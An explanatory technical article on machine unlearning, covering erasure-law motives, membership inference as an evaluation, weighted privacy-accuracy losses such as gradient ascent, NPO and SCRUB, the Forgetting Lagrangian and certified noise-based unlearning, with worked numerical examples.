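# Balancing accuracy against privacy in machine unlearning: weighted losses and how their multipliers are chosen

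## Forgetting chosen data while keeping a model accurate

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Training fits the model's many adjustable numbers, called weights, to examples such as labelled photographs or pages of text. Deleting a photograph from storage doesn't change the weights, which may still carry traces of it. Removing those traces tends to make the model less accurate on everything else, so the designer of an unlearning method has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much forgetting.

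The main legal motive for unlearning is *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay if one of several listed grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), counts this among the data rights that people exercise most often, though it is not absolute. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, holds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the right applies to the model itself when someone could extract personal data from it, as is generally the case with large language models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that copyright disputes and contracts produce similar requests.

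The sure way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. This may take minutes for a small model, but it is expensive for a large one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's final training runs for released models cost about $500 million in 2024, excluding the much larger sum spent on experiments. Training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. No company will spend that much on each deletion request. The CNIL accepts that if a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, the company may in principle refuse because retraining costs too much. But it also warns that companies may have to grant such requests in the future if unlearning techniques improve.

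Some methods reduce the computation needed for retraining while keeping the result exact. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes one that splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines the predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model trained on the deleted data. This works if every part is big enough to train a decent model, but it takes a lot of computation when the models are large. Approximate unlearning instead briefly adjusts the finished model's weights, aiming for a result close to what retraining would have produced. It usually takes much less computation, but for deep neural networks it rarely comes with a usable guarantee.

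### The data sets and the model to match

Suppose a company trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and must now remove 100 of them. Those 100 are the forget set, and the other 49,900 are the retain set. Held-out data are photographs from the same source that were not used in training, so they show how the model treats images it cannot have memorised. Some methods also use held-out data during unlearning. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses a labelled held-out set to build a reference for how the model should respond. The retrained model is the one the company would get by training from scratch on the 49,900 alone, and it is the standard for successful unlearning. A company that had this model would not need to unlearn, so researchers mostly train it on small benchmarks to check how close a method comes to it.

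Two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, because the order of the examples and the random starting point can differ. Formal definitions of "close" therefore compare the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such definition. For any set of possible models, it compares the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in that set, and neither probability may exceed a fixed multiple of the other plus a small constant.

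Researchers also use the word "unlearning" for other aims, such as stopping a language model from helping with weapons or from reproducing the Harry Potter books. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the removal of specific training examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues draw much the same distinction, but would keep "machine unlearning" for specific examples and find other names for the rest. Another position paper, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), argues for shifting the focus from retraining to a model's outputs. For an erasure request, though, the retrained model seems the natural standard for comparison, since it is the model that would exist if the company had never used that person's data.

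### Loss, gradient steps and KL divergence

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does, and training searches for weights that make it small. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Training lowers the average loss in many small gradient steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

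new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss falls by about η times the squared length of the gradient, so a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of length 2 reduce it by about 0.04. Reversing the sign of the step makes the loss rise by about as much. Taking these reversed steps on the forget set is one of the simplest ways to make a model perform worse on it.

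The same weights determine the model's loss on both the forget set and the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out how a step taken for one set changes the loss on the other, which depends on how closely the two gradients align. In their extreme case, the two sets are identical, so it is impossible to raise the loss on one while keeping it low on the other. Real forget sets are rarely this extreme, but a cat photograph to be forgotten still has a lot in common with the cat photographs in the retain set.

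KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is the average of log(p/q), taken over outcomes drawn from p. It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. Say the retrained model, shown a blurry picture, gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, while the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the first to the second is

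0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is useful in unlearning because two models can pick the same label with quite different levels of confidence.

### Membership inference and the 19.3% example

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues describe it as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an example from the forget set or from data never used in training. An attacker receives the example and the model, and guesses which set the example came from. If unlearned models were distributed exactly like retrained ones, no attacker could do better than chance. However, an attacker's failure is only weak evidence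 of successful unlearning, because a poorly designed attack also does no better than chance.

A model can correctly classify an image it has never trained on, so whether it gets an image wrong is not a reliable test of whether it has forgotten it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose 100 training images from one class as the forget set. The original network misclassified none of the 100. A network retrained without them misclassified 19.3%, give or take 4.5 points between runs. It got about four in five right because it had trained on plenty of similar images.

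So a network that got all 100 wrong would stand out. A crude attacker might look only at whether the network's answer is correct, and be as likely to receive a forget-set image as a test image. The table uses error rates from Golatkar and colleagues for the original and retrained networks, and adds an imaginary network that gets every forget-set image wrong but otherwise matches the retrained one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

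| Network | Errors on the forget set | Errors on test images | Crude attacker guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 14.4% | 57% |
| Retrained | 19.3% | 14.6% | 52% |
| Imaginary, all 100 wrong | 100% | 14.6% | 93% |

For the original network, the attacker guesses that correctly classified images are from the forget set. For the other two, it is better to guess that the misclassified images are. The 52% for the retrained network cannot come from memorisation, because the 100 images were not in its training data. They all belong to one class, which may be slightly harder than average, and the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. The imaginary network leaks far more information than the original network. Stopping at 0% would be under-unlearning, and continuing to 100% is over-unlearning.

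The right error rate also depends on what is in the forget set. When Golatkar and colleagues removed an entire class, the retrained network had no examples of that class to learn from and got every forgotten image wrong, so the correct target was 100%. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a popular shortcut that avoids retraining, which is to bring performance on the forget set close to the original model's performance on held-out test data. This is roughly right for the 100 images (14.4% against 19.3%), but it would be badly wrong for the whole class. Triantafillou and colleagues say that unlearning should remove only the "additional knowledge" that came from training on the forget set.

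### The combined loss

Many unlearning methods put the two goals into a single loss, a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ × task term + λ₂ × privacy term

The task term, usually the average cross-entropy loss on the retain set, keeps the model accurate. The privacy term is meant to fall as the model reveals less about the forget set, and designers have tried many quantities for it. The positive multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

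The multipliers set how much a change in one term counts relative to a change in the other. Suppose a small change to the model's weights would raise the task term by 0.02 and lower the privacy term by 0.05. With both multipliers at 1, L falls by 0.03, so the change counts as an improvement. With λ₁ at 3, the same change raises L by 0.01, because the task term now adds 0.06 while the privacy term still subtracts 0.05. Doubling both multipliers doubles L everywhere but doesn't move its minimum, so only their ratio affects the final balance. Many papers therefore fix one multiplier at 1 and write the other as λ.

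Golatkar and colleagues already used a loss of this form in 2019. They added the loss on the retain set to λ times a KL divergence between two distributions of weights, one for networks that had trained on the forget set and then gone through the forgetting procedure, and the other for networks that had never trained on it. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, with both multipliers set to 1. Other losses have many more terms. For one type of deletion, *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses multipliers of 0.22 for accuracy on retained text, 0.01 for staying near the original model's predictions, and 1.35 and 0.60 for two of the forgetting terms.

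The terms have different natural sizes, and a term with a small multiplier can still dominate if its gradient is large. The multipliers therefore do not show each term's share of importance. The person who sets them also cannot say beforehand how much forgetting or accuracy will result, and Chen and colleagues object to weighted sums for this reason.

### The Pareto front

When two goals conflict, usually no single outcome is best for both. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other.

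Khan and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, which had to forget facts about invented authors. They measured leakage, the share of probing questions that still drew out something close to the forgotten answer, and perplexity on the retained text, which is the exponential of the average loss per word or word fragment. Lower is better for both, but among the four methods here, those with less leakage had higher perplexity. DPO had 99.88% leakage and a perplexity of 1.24, and SELU had 92.88% and 1.29. GraphSU, their own method, had 46.83% and 3.27. GRU had the least leakage, at 38.13%, but a perplexity of 79.11.

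Moving from any of these four points to another improves one measure and worsens the other, so all four lie on the front that they form together. A fifth method with 95% leakage and a perplexity of 5 would not lie on the front, because SELU does better on both measures. Choosing among the methods on the front requires another criterion. Khan and colleagues required a perplexity below 10, which rules out GRU, and chose GraphSU because it has the least leakage of the remaining methods. Their limit is reasonable, but someone with a stricter one could end up with SELU.

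A front drawn from a few methods can also move. Liu and colleagues argue that better selection of the examples to forget and retain shifts it outward, giving more forgetting for the same loss of accuracy. The leakage axis also has the flaw shown by the CIFAR-10 example, because a model scores better for every answer it fails to give, including answers that a retrained model might give too. A front that measured privacy properly would plot distance from the retrained model on the horizontal axis.

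## A case where the multiplier's effect can be calculated

With most combined losses, learning what a given λ does requires running the training and measuring the result. The Forgetting Lagrangian, a loss that Golatkar and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an exception. If the retain loss has a simple enough shape, a few lines of algebra give the amount of forgetting and the drop in accuracy for any λ. The name comes from the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimisation, although here a person picks λ in advance and no algorithm adjusts it.

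Their method takes the weights w of a finished network and applies a "scrubbing" function S, which may add random noise. In symbols, the loss is

L = E[retain loss at S(w)] + λ × KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) )

D is the full training data, Dᵣ is the retain set, and E is the average over the randomness in S. The KL divergence compares the scrubbed weights with a reference, which comes from training on the retain set alone and then applying S₀, a function that must not depend on the forget set. In the calculations below, S₀ only adds noise to the retrained weights.

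Comparing weights is stricter than comparing predictions. Golatkar and colleagues prove that whatever an attacker computes from the two sets of weights, the KL divergence between the results cannot exceed the divergence between the weights. A small second term therefore protects against an attacker who has a copy of the network as well as one who can only send it images.

### Why noise alone is not enough

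If training sets a network's only weight to 1.1 with the forget set and to 1.0 without it, anyone who reads the weight can tell whether the forget set was used. Adding Gaussian noise of variance s to the weight in both cases makes the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions 0.1²/(2s) nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A variance of 0.05 gives 0.1 nats, and a variance of 50 gives 0.0001 nats, which is close to perfect forgetting.

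Noise of variance 50 typically moves the weight by about 7, so the scrubbed value is almost unrelated to the trained value. The second term still goes to zero because the same noise has ruined the reference model too, so without the retain loss the best noise level would be infinite.

### Deriving the best noise

Golatkar and colleagues split S into two parts. A correction h(w) moves the weights towards w′, the weights that retraining from the same random seed would have produced. Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ then hides the remaining error. The task is to find the Σ that minimises L.

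The noise's effect on accuracy depends on how sharply the retain loss curves as the weights move. The Hessian B, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures this curvature. If the loss is quadratic near h(w), the noise raises it on average by ½ tr(BΣ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The slope of the loss doesn't affect this average because the noise averages to zero.

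To calculate the leakage, we fix the random seed. The two distributions are then Gaussians centred at h(w) and w′ with the same covariance Σ, so their KL divergence is ½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′). If the error h(w) − w′ is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ_h, the average divergence is ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h). This is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, since knowing the seed can only help an attacker.

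Adding the pieces gives

L = retain loss at h(w) + ½ tr(BΣ) + (λ/2) tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h)

Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives B = λ Σ⁻¹Σ_hΣ⁻¹, and multiplying by Σ on both sides gives

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h

The best noise is large in directions where the correction is inaccurate and small in directions where the retain loss curves steeply. The noise grows in every direction in proportion to √λ.

### The one-weight case

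With one weight, the matrices become numbers: a curvature b, an error variance σ² and a noise variance s. The condition is then bs² = λσ², so

s = σ√(λ/b)

The retain loss rises by bs/2, and the leakage bound is σ²/(2s). The table uses b = 4 and σ = 0.1. Its last column gives an upper bound on how often an attacker can correctly tell whether a weight is the scrubbed one or the noisy retrained one, when each is equally likely. This bound follows from the leakage bound by Pinsker's inequality.

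| λ | Noise variance s | Rise in retain loss | Leakage bound (nats) | Attacker right at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 54% |

Quadrupling λ halves the leakage bound and doubles the increase in retain loss. Their product is always σ²b/4, which is 0.01 here, so the possible outcomes form a Pareto front, and λ determines the point on it. The multiplier is also the rate at which retain loss rises as the leakage bound falls at that point. When λ is 4, lowering the bound by another 0.001 nats raises retain loss by about 0.004. When λ is 100, the same reduction raises it by about 0.1.

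A better correction moves the curve itself, which no choice of λ can do. Halving σ to 0.05 divides the product by four, and at λ = 1 both the loss in accuracy and the leakage bound fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Bringing the weights closer to w′ before adding noise may therefore help more than carefully tuning λ.

### What it cost on CIFAR-10

A real network can have millions of weights, and B has a row and a column for each. Golatkar and colleagues approximated B with the Fisher information matrix F, which they estimated from the network's gradients, and kept only the diagonal, one number per weight. Ideally, the correction would be a Newton step, which moves the weights straight to the minimum of a quadratic loss. The diagonal approximation proved too crude for this, so they left the correction out and all the forgetting had to come from noise.

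Fisher forgetting takes the noise from the formula, which makes its standard deviation for each weight proportional to F^(−1/4), but F^(−1/2) worked better in practice. A weight with 16 times the curvature of another gets half as much noise under the first rule and a quarter as much under the second.

Variational forgetting uses gradient descent to find the noise that minimises the average retain loss minus λ log|Σ|, where |Σ|, the determinant of the noise covariance, grows as the noise spreads. The aim is to add as much noise as possible in all directions, since nobody knows in which direction the forget set pushed the weights. With one weight and a quadratic loss of curvature b, the best noise variance is s = 2λ/b, and the retain loss rises by exactly λ whatever the curvature. Golatkar and colleagues set λ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both methods. Under the same quadratic assumption, this adds 0.5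 to the loss of a network with a million weights. Because the increase grows with the number of weights, a value of λ that suits one network can easily be wrong for a larger one.

The test was the one described earlier, in which a small image network had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class.

| Network | Test error | Error on the retain set | Error on the forget set | Leakage bound (nats) |
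|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 14.6% | 0.0% | 19.3% | – |
| Fisher forgetting | 19.8% | 8.0% | 23.3% | 33,400 |
| Variational forgetting | 20.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% | 21,600 |

To forget 100 images, both methods lost five or six points of test accuracy and misclassified about one in twelve of the images they were supposed to keep. The retain errors also varied a lot between the three runs, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 5.2 points. Fisher forgetting brought the error on the forget set close to that of the retrained network. Variational forgetting left it well below that level, which is under-unlearning, even though its leakage bound is lower. Training further on the retain set and taking reversed gradient steps on the forget set both need less computation and kept test error at about 13.5%, but they left the error on the forget set at zero.

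The leakage bounds are the weakest part of the result. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once a bound reaches 2 nats, and these bounds are in the tens of thousands. The true leakage may be far lower, but the bounds don't guarantee that. Computing them also requires the retrained network, which a company would not have.

Several assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for deep networks. The loss is not quadratic, although Golatkar and colleagues found that it was convex and almost flat along the straight line between the original and retrained weights. This is encouraging, but it covers only one direction, and the noise is added in all of them. The diagonal of F ignores interactions between weights, and it had already failed when used for the Newton step.

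The method also needs stable training, meaning that removing a few examples barely changes the final weights. Over many epochs (passes through the data), two runs of a large network can end up with very different weights. Golatkar and colleagues limited this by first training the network on a related data set, CIFAR-100, so that the runs with and without the forget set started from the same weights and had less time to diverge. As a result, the bound cannot cover anything the network learned from CIFAR-100. Even with stable training, a larger forget set leaves more leakage at the same λ.

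### Choosing the guarantee first

In certified unlearning, the designer first chooses how much leakage to allow, then calculates the noise from that. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defined the guarantee with two numbers, ε and δ. In the definition given earlier, which compares probabilities under unlearning and retraining, e^ε is the fixed multiple and δ is the small constant. An ε of 1 allows a multiple of about 2.7, and an ε of 0.1 allows about 1.1. Many later papers use a noisy version of the retrained model as the reference, as the Forgetting Lagrangian does.

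Getting close to the retrained weights is not enough to meet this definition. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects a separate weight. That weight is exactly zero if the example was absent, so an unlearning method that leaves it tiny but non-zero still reveals that the example was in the training data. Their own method for linear models takes a Newton step and masks the remaining error with a random term, which they add to the loss during the original training. They calculate the size of this term from ε, δ and a bound on the error. For least-squares regression the Newton step is exact, so the random term is unnecessary.

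Many certified methods use a standard formula for Gaussian noise, which Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, state as

noise standard deviation = (sensitivity/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The sensitivity is the furthest a deletion could move the weights. In the one-weight example, suppose 0.1 is the maximum error instead of a typical one. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise variance must then be about 0.23, which raises the retain loss by about 0.47. The Forgetting Lagrangian would give the same noise at λ ≈ 22, so there is in effect still a multiplier, but the guarantee now determines it. Halving ε quadruples both the noise variance and the rise in retain loss.

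The formula does not limit this drop in accuracy, which can be severe for neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any network and any loss function. Its method shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size, then takes many training steps on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed at each one. Ordinary training on the retain set can then recover lost accuracy without weakening the guarantee, because it does not use the forget set.

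In one of Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, but after about one epoch it had recovered and was higher than with retraining from scratch. Their methods reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining, and the better method reached 50% in 23 epochs, compared with 30. These are low accuracies from a network with only 20,000 weights. With a larger network already trained on public images, where they had to unlearn only the last few layers, the saving at 85% accuracy was about 10%. They warn that the method gets harder to use as the number of weights grows.

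Independent noise accumulates across weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a million weights moves the whole set a distance of about 10, while the useful part of each step has a fixed maximum length. When Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small vision transformer in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps.

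Dolgova and Stich also argue that the guarantee is too strong, because it holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If a few noisy steps from the trained model gave good accuracy, the same steps from random weights would have to do nearly as well, which would make them a faster way to train from scratch. Their version assumes only that the original and retrained weights lie within a certain distance of each other, and adds noise to one block of weights at a time. After forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class, it reached 83.4% test accuracy, against 86.1% for retraining. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of their distance estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs.

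In other recent work, Heinzler and colleagues show that unlearning can use less noise because it needs to allow only for the retain set the company actually has. The usual sensitivity bound allows for the worst possible data set, where the retain loss might be almost flat and one deletion could move the weights a long way. For a Newton step, the bound on the error falls with the cube of the curvature, so ten times the curvature means a thousandth of the noise. In their experiments with logistic regression on handwritten digits, worst-case noise often left the classifier close to random guessing, while a classifier with the smaller noise could nearly match a retrained one.

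### Noise for each example

Sensitivity also differs between training examples. An ordinary cat photograph among thousands may hardly affect the weights, while a strange or mislabelled one can change them a lot. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, measure this with a per-instance privacy loss. They calculate it from the size of the example's gradient at points throughout training, and it bounds how far the distribution of trained models would shift if that example were missing.

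Sepahvand and colleagues prove that, for training with noise, the number of steps sufficient to unlearn an example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss. They also ranked the images in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, by privacy loss and built forget sets of 1,000 images with different average losses. Sets with higher losses took longer to unlearn, even with ordinary training and no added noise. The theory is much weaker for groups. When they calculated existing bounds for whole forget sets, the bounds did not distinguish between sets that took clearly different times to unlearn.

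Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, use the deleted example's own sensitivity to calculate how much noise each request needs, which a ranking alone cannot provide. They tested this on a linear model that estimates depth in photographs of rooms, trained on 38,400 image patches. The median patch needed 11 times less noise than a single level safe for every patch, and 98.9% of patches needed at most half that level. With a quadratic loss, the drop in accuracy grows with the square of the noise level, so 11 times less noise would make the drop about 121 times smaller.

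At a strict ε of 0.1, the model's typical error after forgetting was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches that Benarroch and colleagues examined closely, compared with 4.5 metres under uniform noise. The noise level itself now reveals a little about the deleted example, and they account for this separately.

They also found that the Newton-step guarantee depends heavily on whether training has finished. After 1,000 training steps its ε was about 4,000, too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee, and it became competitive only after 5,000 or more steps. Their own method gave an ε between roughly 1 and 10 throughout. However, it requires a convex loss, and when the original training is noisy they can prove the full result only for ridge regression, a form of linear regression. For deep networks, they cannot yet bound how much a single example moves the weights during training.

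## What the privacy term measures and where it stops

The Forgetting Lagrangian compares distributions of weights, but most unlearning methods calculate the privacy term from the model's own outputs on the forget set. This takes little computation, but training pushes the model toward outputs that minimize the term, even if the retrained model's outputs don't.

Suppose the forget set contains a blurry photograph labelled "cat", and let p be the probability that the network gives to that label. The original network memorised the photograph and gives 0.9, while the retrained network would give 0.2. A good privacy term would bring p down to 0.2 and leave it there.

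### Reversing the loss

The simplest privacy term is log p, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Minimising it is called gradient ascent, because it means taking the reversed gradient steps described earlier. The term is zero when p is 1 and falls without limit as p approaches zero, so minimising it pushes the network towards assigning zero probability to the photograph being a cat.

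The gradient with respect to log p is always 1. But a classifier computes p from a score for each class, and the gradient with respect to the "cat" score is 1 − p. This gradient is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so it grows as the network forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps.

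Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, instead blame the gradient with respect to p itself, which is 1/p and rises from 1.1 to 100 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.01. But p also responds less and less to the score as it nears zero, which largely cancels that rise. The problem seems to be that the push never fades. Their remedy, which works under either explanation, multiplies the gradient for each token (a word or word fragment) by p^α. They mostly set α to 5 or 7. With α = 5, the push on log p is 0.59 when p is 0.9 and only 0.0003 when p is 0.2.

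Adding a task term to gradient ascent gives GradDiff, short for gradient difference. In the notation of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, it minimises

average of log p on the forget set + λ × average loss on the retain set

NegGrad+, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, is the same loss with multipliers that add up to 1:

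λ × average loss on the retain set − (1 − λ) × average loss on the forget set

Kurmanji and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in small experiments, where the network had to forget 25 of 500 images, and to 0.9999 in larger ones. The task term therefore counted 19 times as much as the privacy term in the small experiments and 9,999 times as much in the larger ones. They warn that small values of λ make training explode quickly. The loss still doesn't determine when to stop at these settings, so they ended training after 10 epochs in the small experiments and 5 in the larger ones.

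The task term, here the retain loss, cannot fall below zero, but log p can fall without limit, so their sum has no minimum if the network can keep lowering p without doing much harm elsewhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives this as the reason language models can produce gibberish after unlearning even when the loss includes a retain term.

### Moving away from a frozen copy

SCRUB, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a "teacher" and trains a "student" that starts with the same weights. Writing d for the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's, the loss is

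α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average cross-entropy on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

The first two terms keep the student accurate, and the last moves it away from the teacher on the forget set. For the cat photograph, the gradient of the last term with respect to the "cat" score is the teacher's probability, 0.9, minus the student's probability, p. This gradient is zero at the start, so in principle something else, such as randomness in training, must first separate the two networks. It then grows as p falls, reaching 0.7 when p is 0.2 and 0.89 when p is 0.01. The divergence contains 0.9 × log(0.9/p), so this term is also unbounded as p approaches zero.

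Kurmanji and colleagues found that minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, and finishes with extra retain epochs if needed to repair the damage. As a result, the balance depends on the number of steps spent on each set as well as on the multipliers. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch on the 100 forget-set images took about 7 steps, and an epoch on the retain set took more than 600. Changing the batch size, the number of images per step, would alter that ratio even if α and γ stayed the same.

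For some purposes the missing stopping point is an advantage. If the forget set contains harmful or biased labels, Kurmanji and colleagues want the network never to predict them. For privacy they add a procedure called rewinding:

1. Save a copy of the student after every epoch.
2. After the last epoch, measure the student's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
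3. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The held-out error is used as an estimate of the retrained network's error on the forget set. In a test with 100 forgotten images, rewinding to an earlier copy of the network cut a simple membership attacker's accuracy from 78% to 59%, compared with 54% for a retrained network. Rewinding can only correct over-unlearning, because if training ends with too low an error on the forget set, there is no better copy to go back to. The procedure also matches only the average error across the forget set, so individual images may still be remembered too well or forgotten too thoroughly.

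### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make the push fade. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and has no preferred ones. If p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer, the loss is

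(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Its gradient with respect to log p is

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent gradient by a factor that is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards zero as p falls. The loss starts at (2/β) × log 2 and cannot go below zero, but it is still lowest at p = 0. NPO therefore slows over-unlearning but, like gradient ascent, does not have its minimum at the retrained model's behaviour.

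The parameter β sets how quickly the push fades. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Once p is small, each further 2.7-fold fall takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last when β is 1, but only about 11% more when β is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier trained with plain gradient descent, the distance the weights move grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their language-model experiments use AdamW, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so in those experiments the fading should matter mostly in relation to the task term.

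In a language model, p is the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens becomes 10% less likely, the answer's probability falls to about 0.5% of its original value. The push is then about 0.01 with β = 1 but still 0.74 with β = 0.1, so a β that seems moderate can stop unlearning almost immediately. Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.5 for ordinary NPO, and 4 or 5 for a version that applies the weight to each token separately.

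In other experiments, the fading hardly matters. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) ran gradient ascent and NPO for 500 steps on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In the run that compares them directly, the average loss on the forget set rose from 1.004 to 1.560 with gradient ascent and to 1.561 with NPO.

Fan and colleagues criticise NPO for measuring progress from the original model. Suppose the original network barely memorised a second photograph, giving it p₀ = 0.25, and the retrained network would also give it 0.2. When both photographs reach 0.2, NPO with β = 1 pushes the first with a strength of 0.36 and the second with 0.89, even though the second needed less forgetting. Fan and colleagues' own method, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's log-probability divided by its length.

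### Aiming at a target

In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the underlying difficulty the "missing targets" problem. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on an example reaches the value that the retrained model would give. That value is unknown and differs between examples, so no single stopping time can be right for all of them.

They solve this by predicting the retrained model's outputs and then training the original model to match them. The prediction comes from a datamodel, a formula that estimates a model's output on one example from the list of examples it trained on. In the basic version, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and use regression to give each training example a coefficient. To predict the output without the forget set, they subtract its coefficients. For the cat photograph, a p of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds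 of 2.2. If the forget set's coefficients add up to 3.6, the predicted log-odds are −1.4, or a p of 0.2.

The model then trains on a sample that includes the forget set, and the loss is the gap between its outputs and the predicted ones. Both the loss and its gradient are zero when the outputs match the predictions on every example. In the image experiments of Georgiev and colleagues, predicted outputs worked nearly as well as those of a retrained model. The drawback is the computation needed to estimate the coefficients, which must be done before the first deletion request.

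When the forget set is a whole class, an estimate can be made with much less computation. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, set the probability of the forgotten class to zero and scale up the others to add to 1. If the forgotten class is "automobile" and the original network gives a picture 90% for "automobile", 8% for "truck" and 2% for "ship", the target is 80% for "truck" and 20% for "ship". They train with cross-entropy against this target, and the gradient for each class score is the current probability minus the target probability.

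The details of the wrong answers matter because a network trained without automobiles mostly labels them as trucks rather than guessing at random. An attacker who checked for this pattern exposed 76% of the forgotten automobiles after gradient ascent, but only 0.1% after retraining. With the new target, the figure was 3% when the researchers adjusted only two layers of the network and 51% when they adjusted all of them, so a good target evidently does not guarantee that training will reach it. The formula would also be wrong for forgetting a single cat photograph, because the retrained network can still recognize cats.

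Other methods use a target that doesn't have to be estimated for each example. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) minimises the KL divergence from the network's prediction to a reference distribution. One of its references gives every class the same probability. With C classes, this divergence equals log C minus the prediction's entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), so it lies between 0 and log C, or about 2.3 for ten classes. The gradient for a class with probability q is q × (log q + entropy), which is zero when all classes are equally likely.

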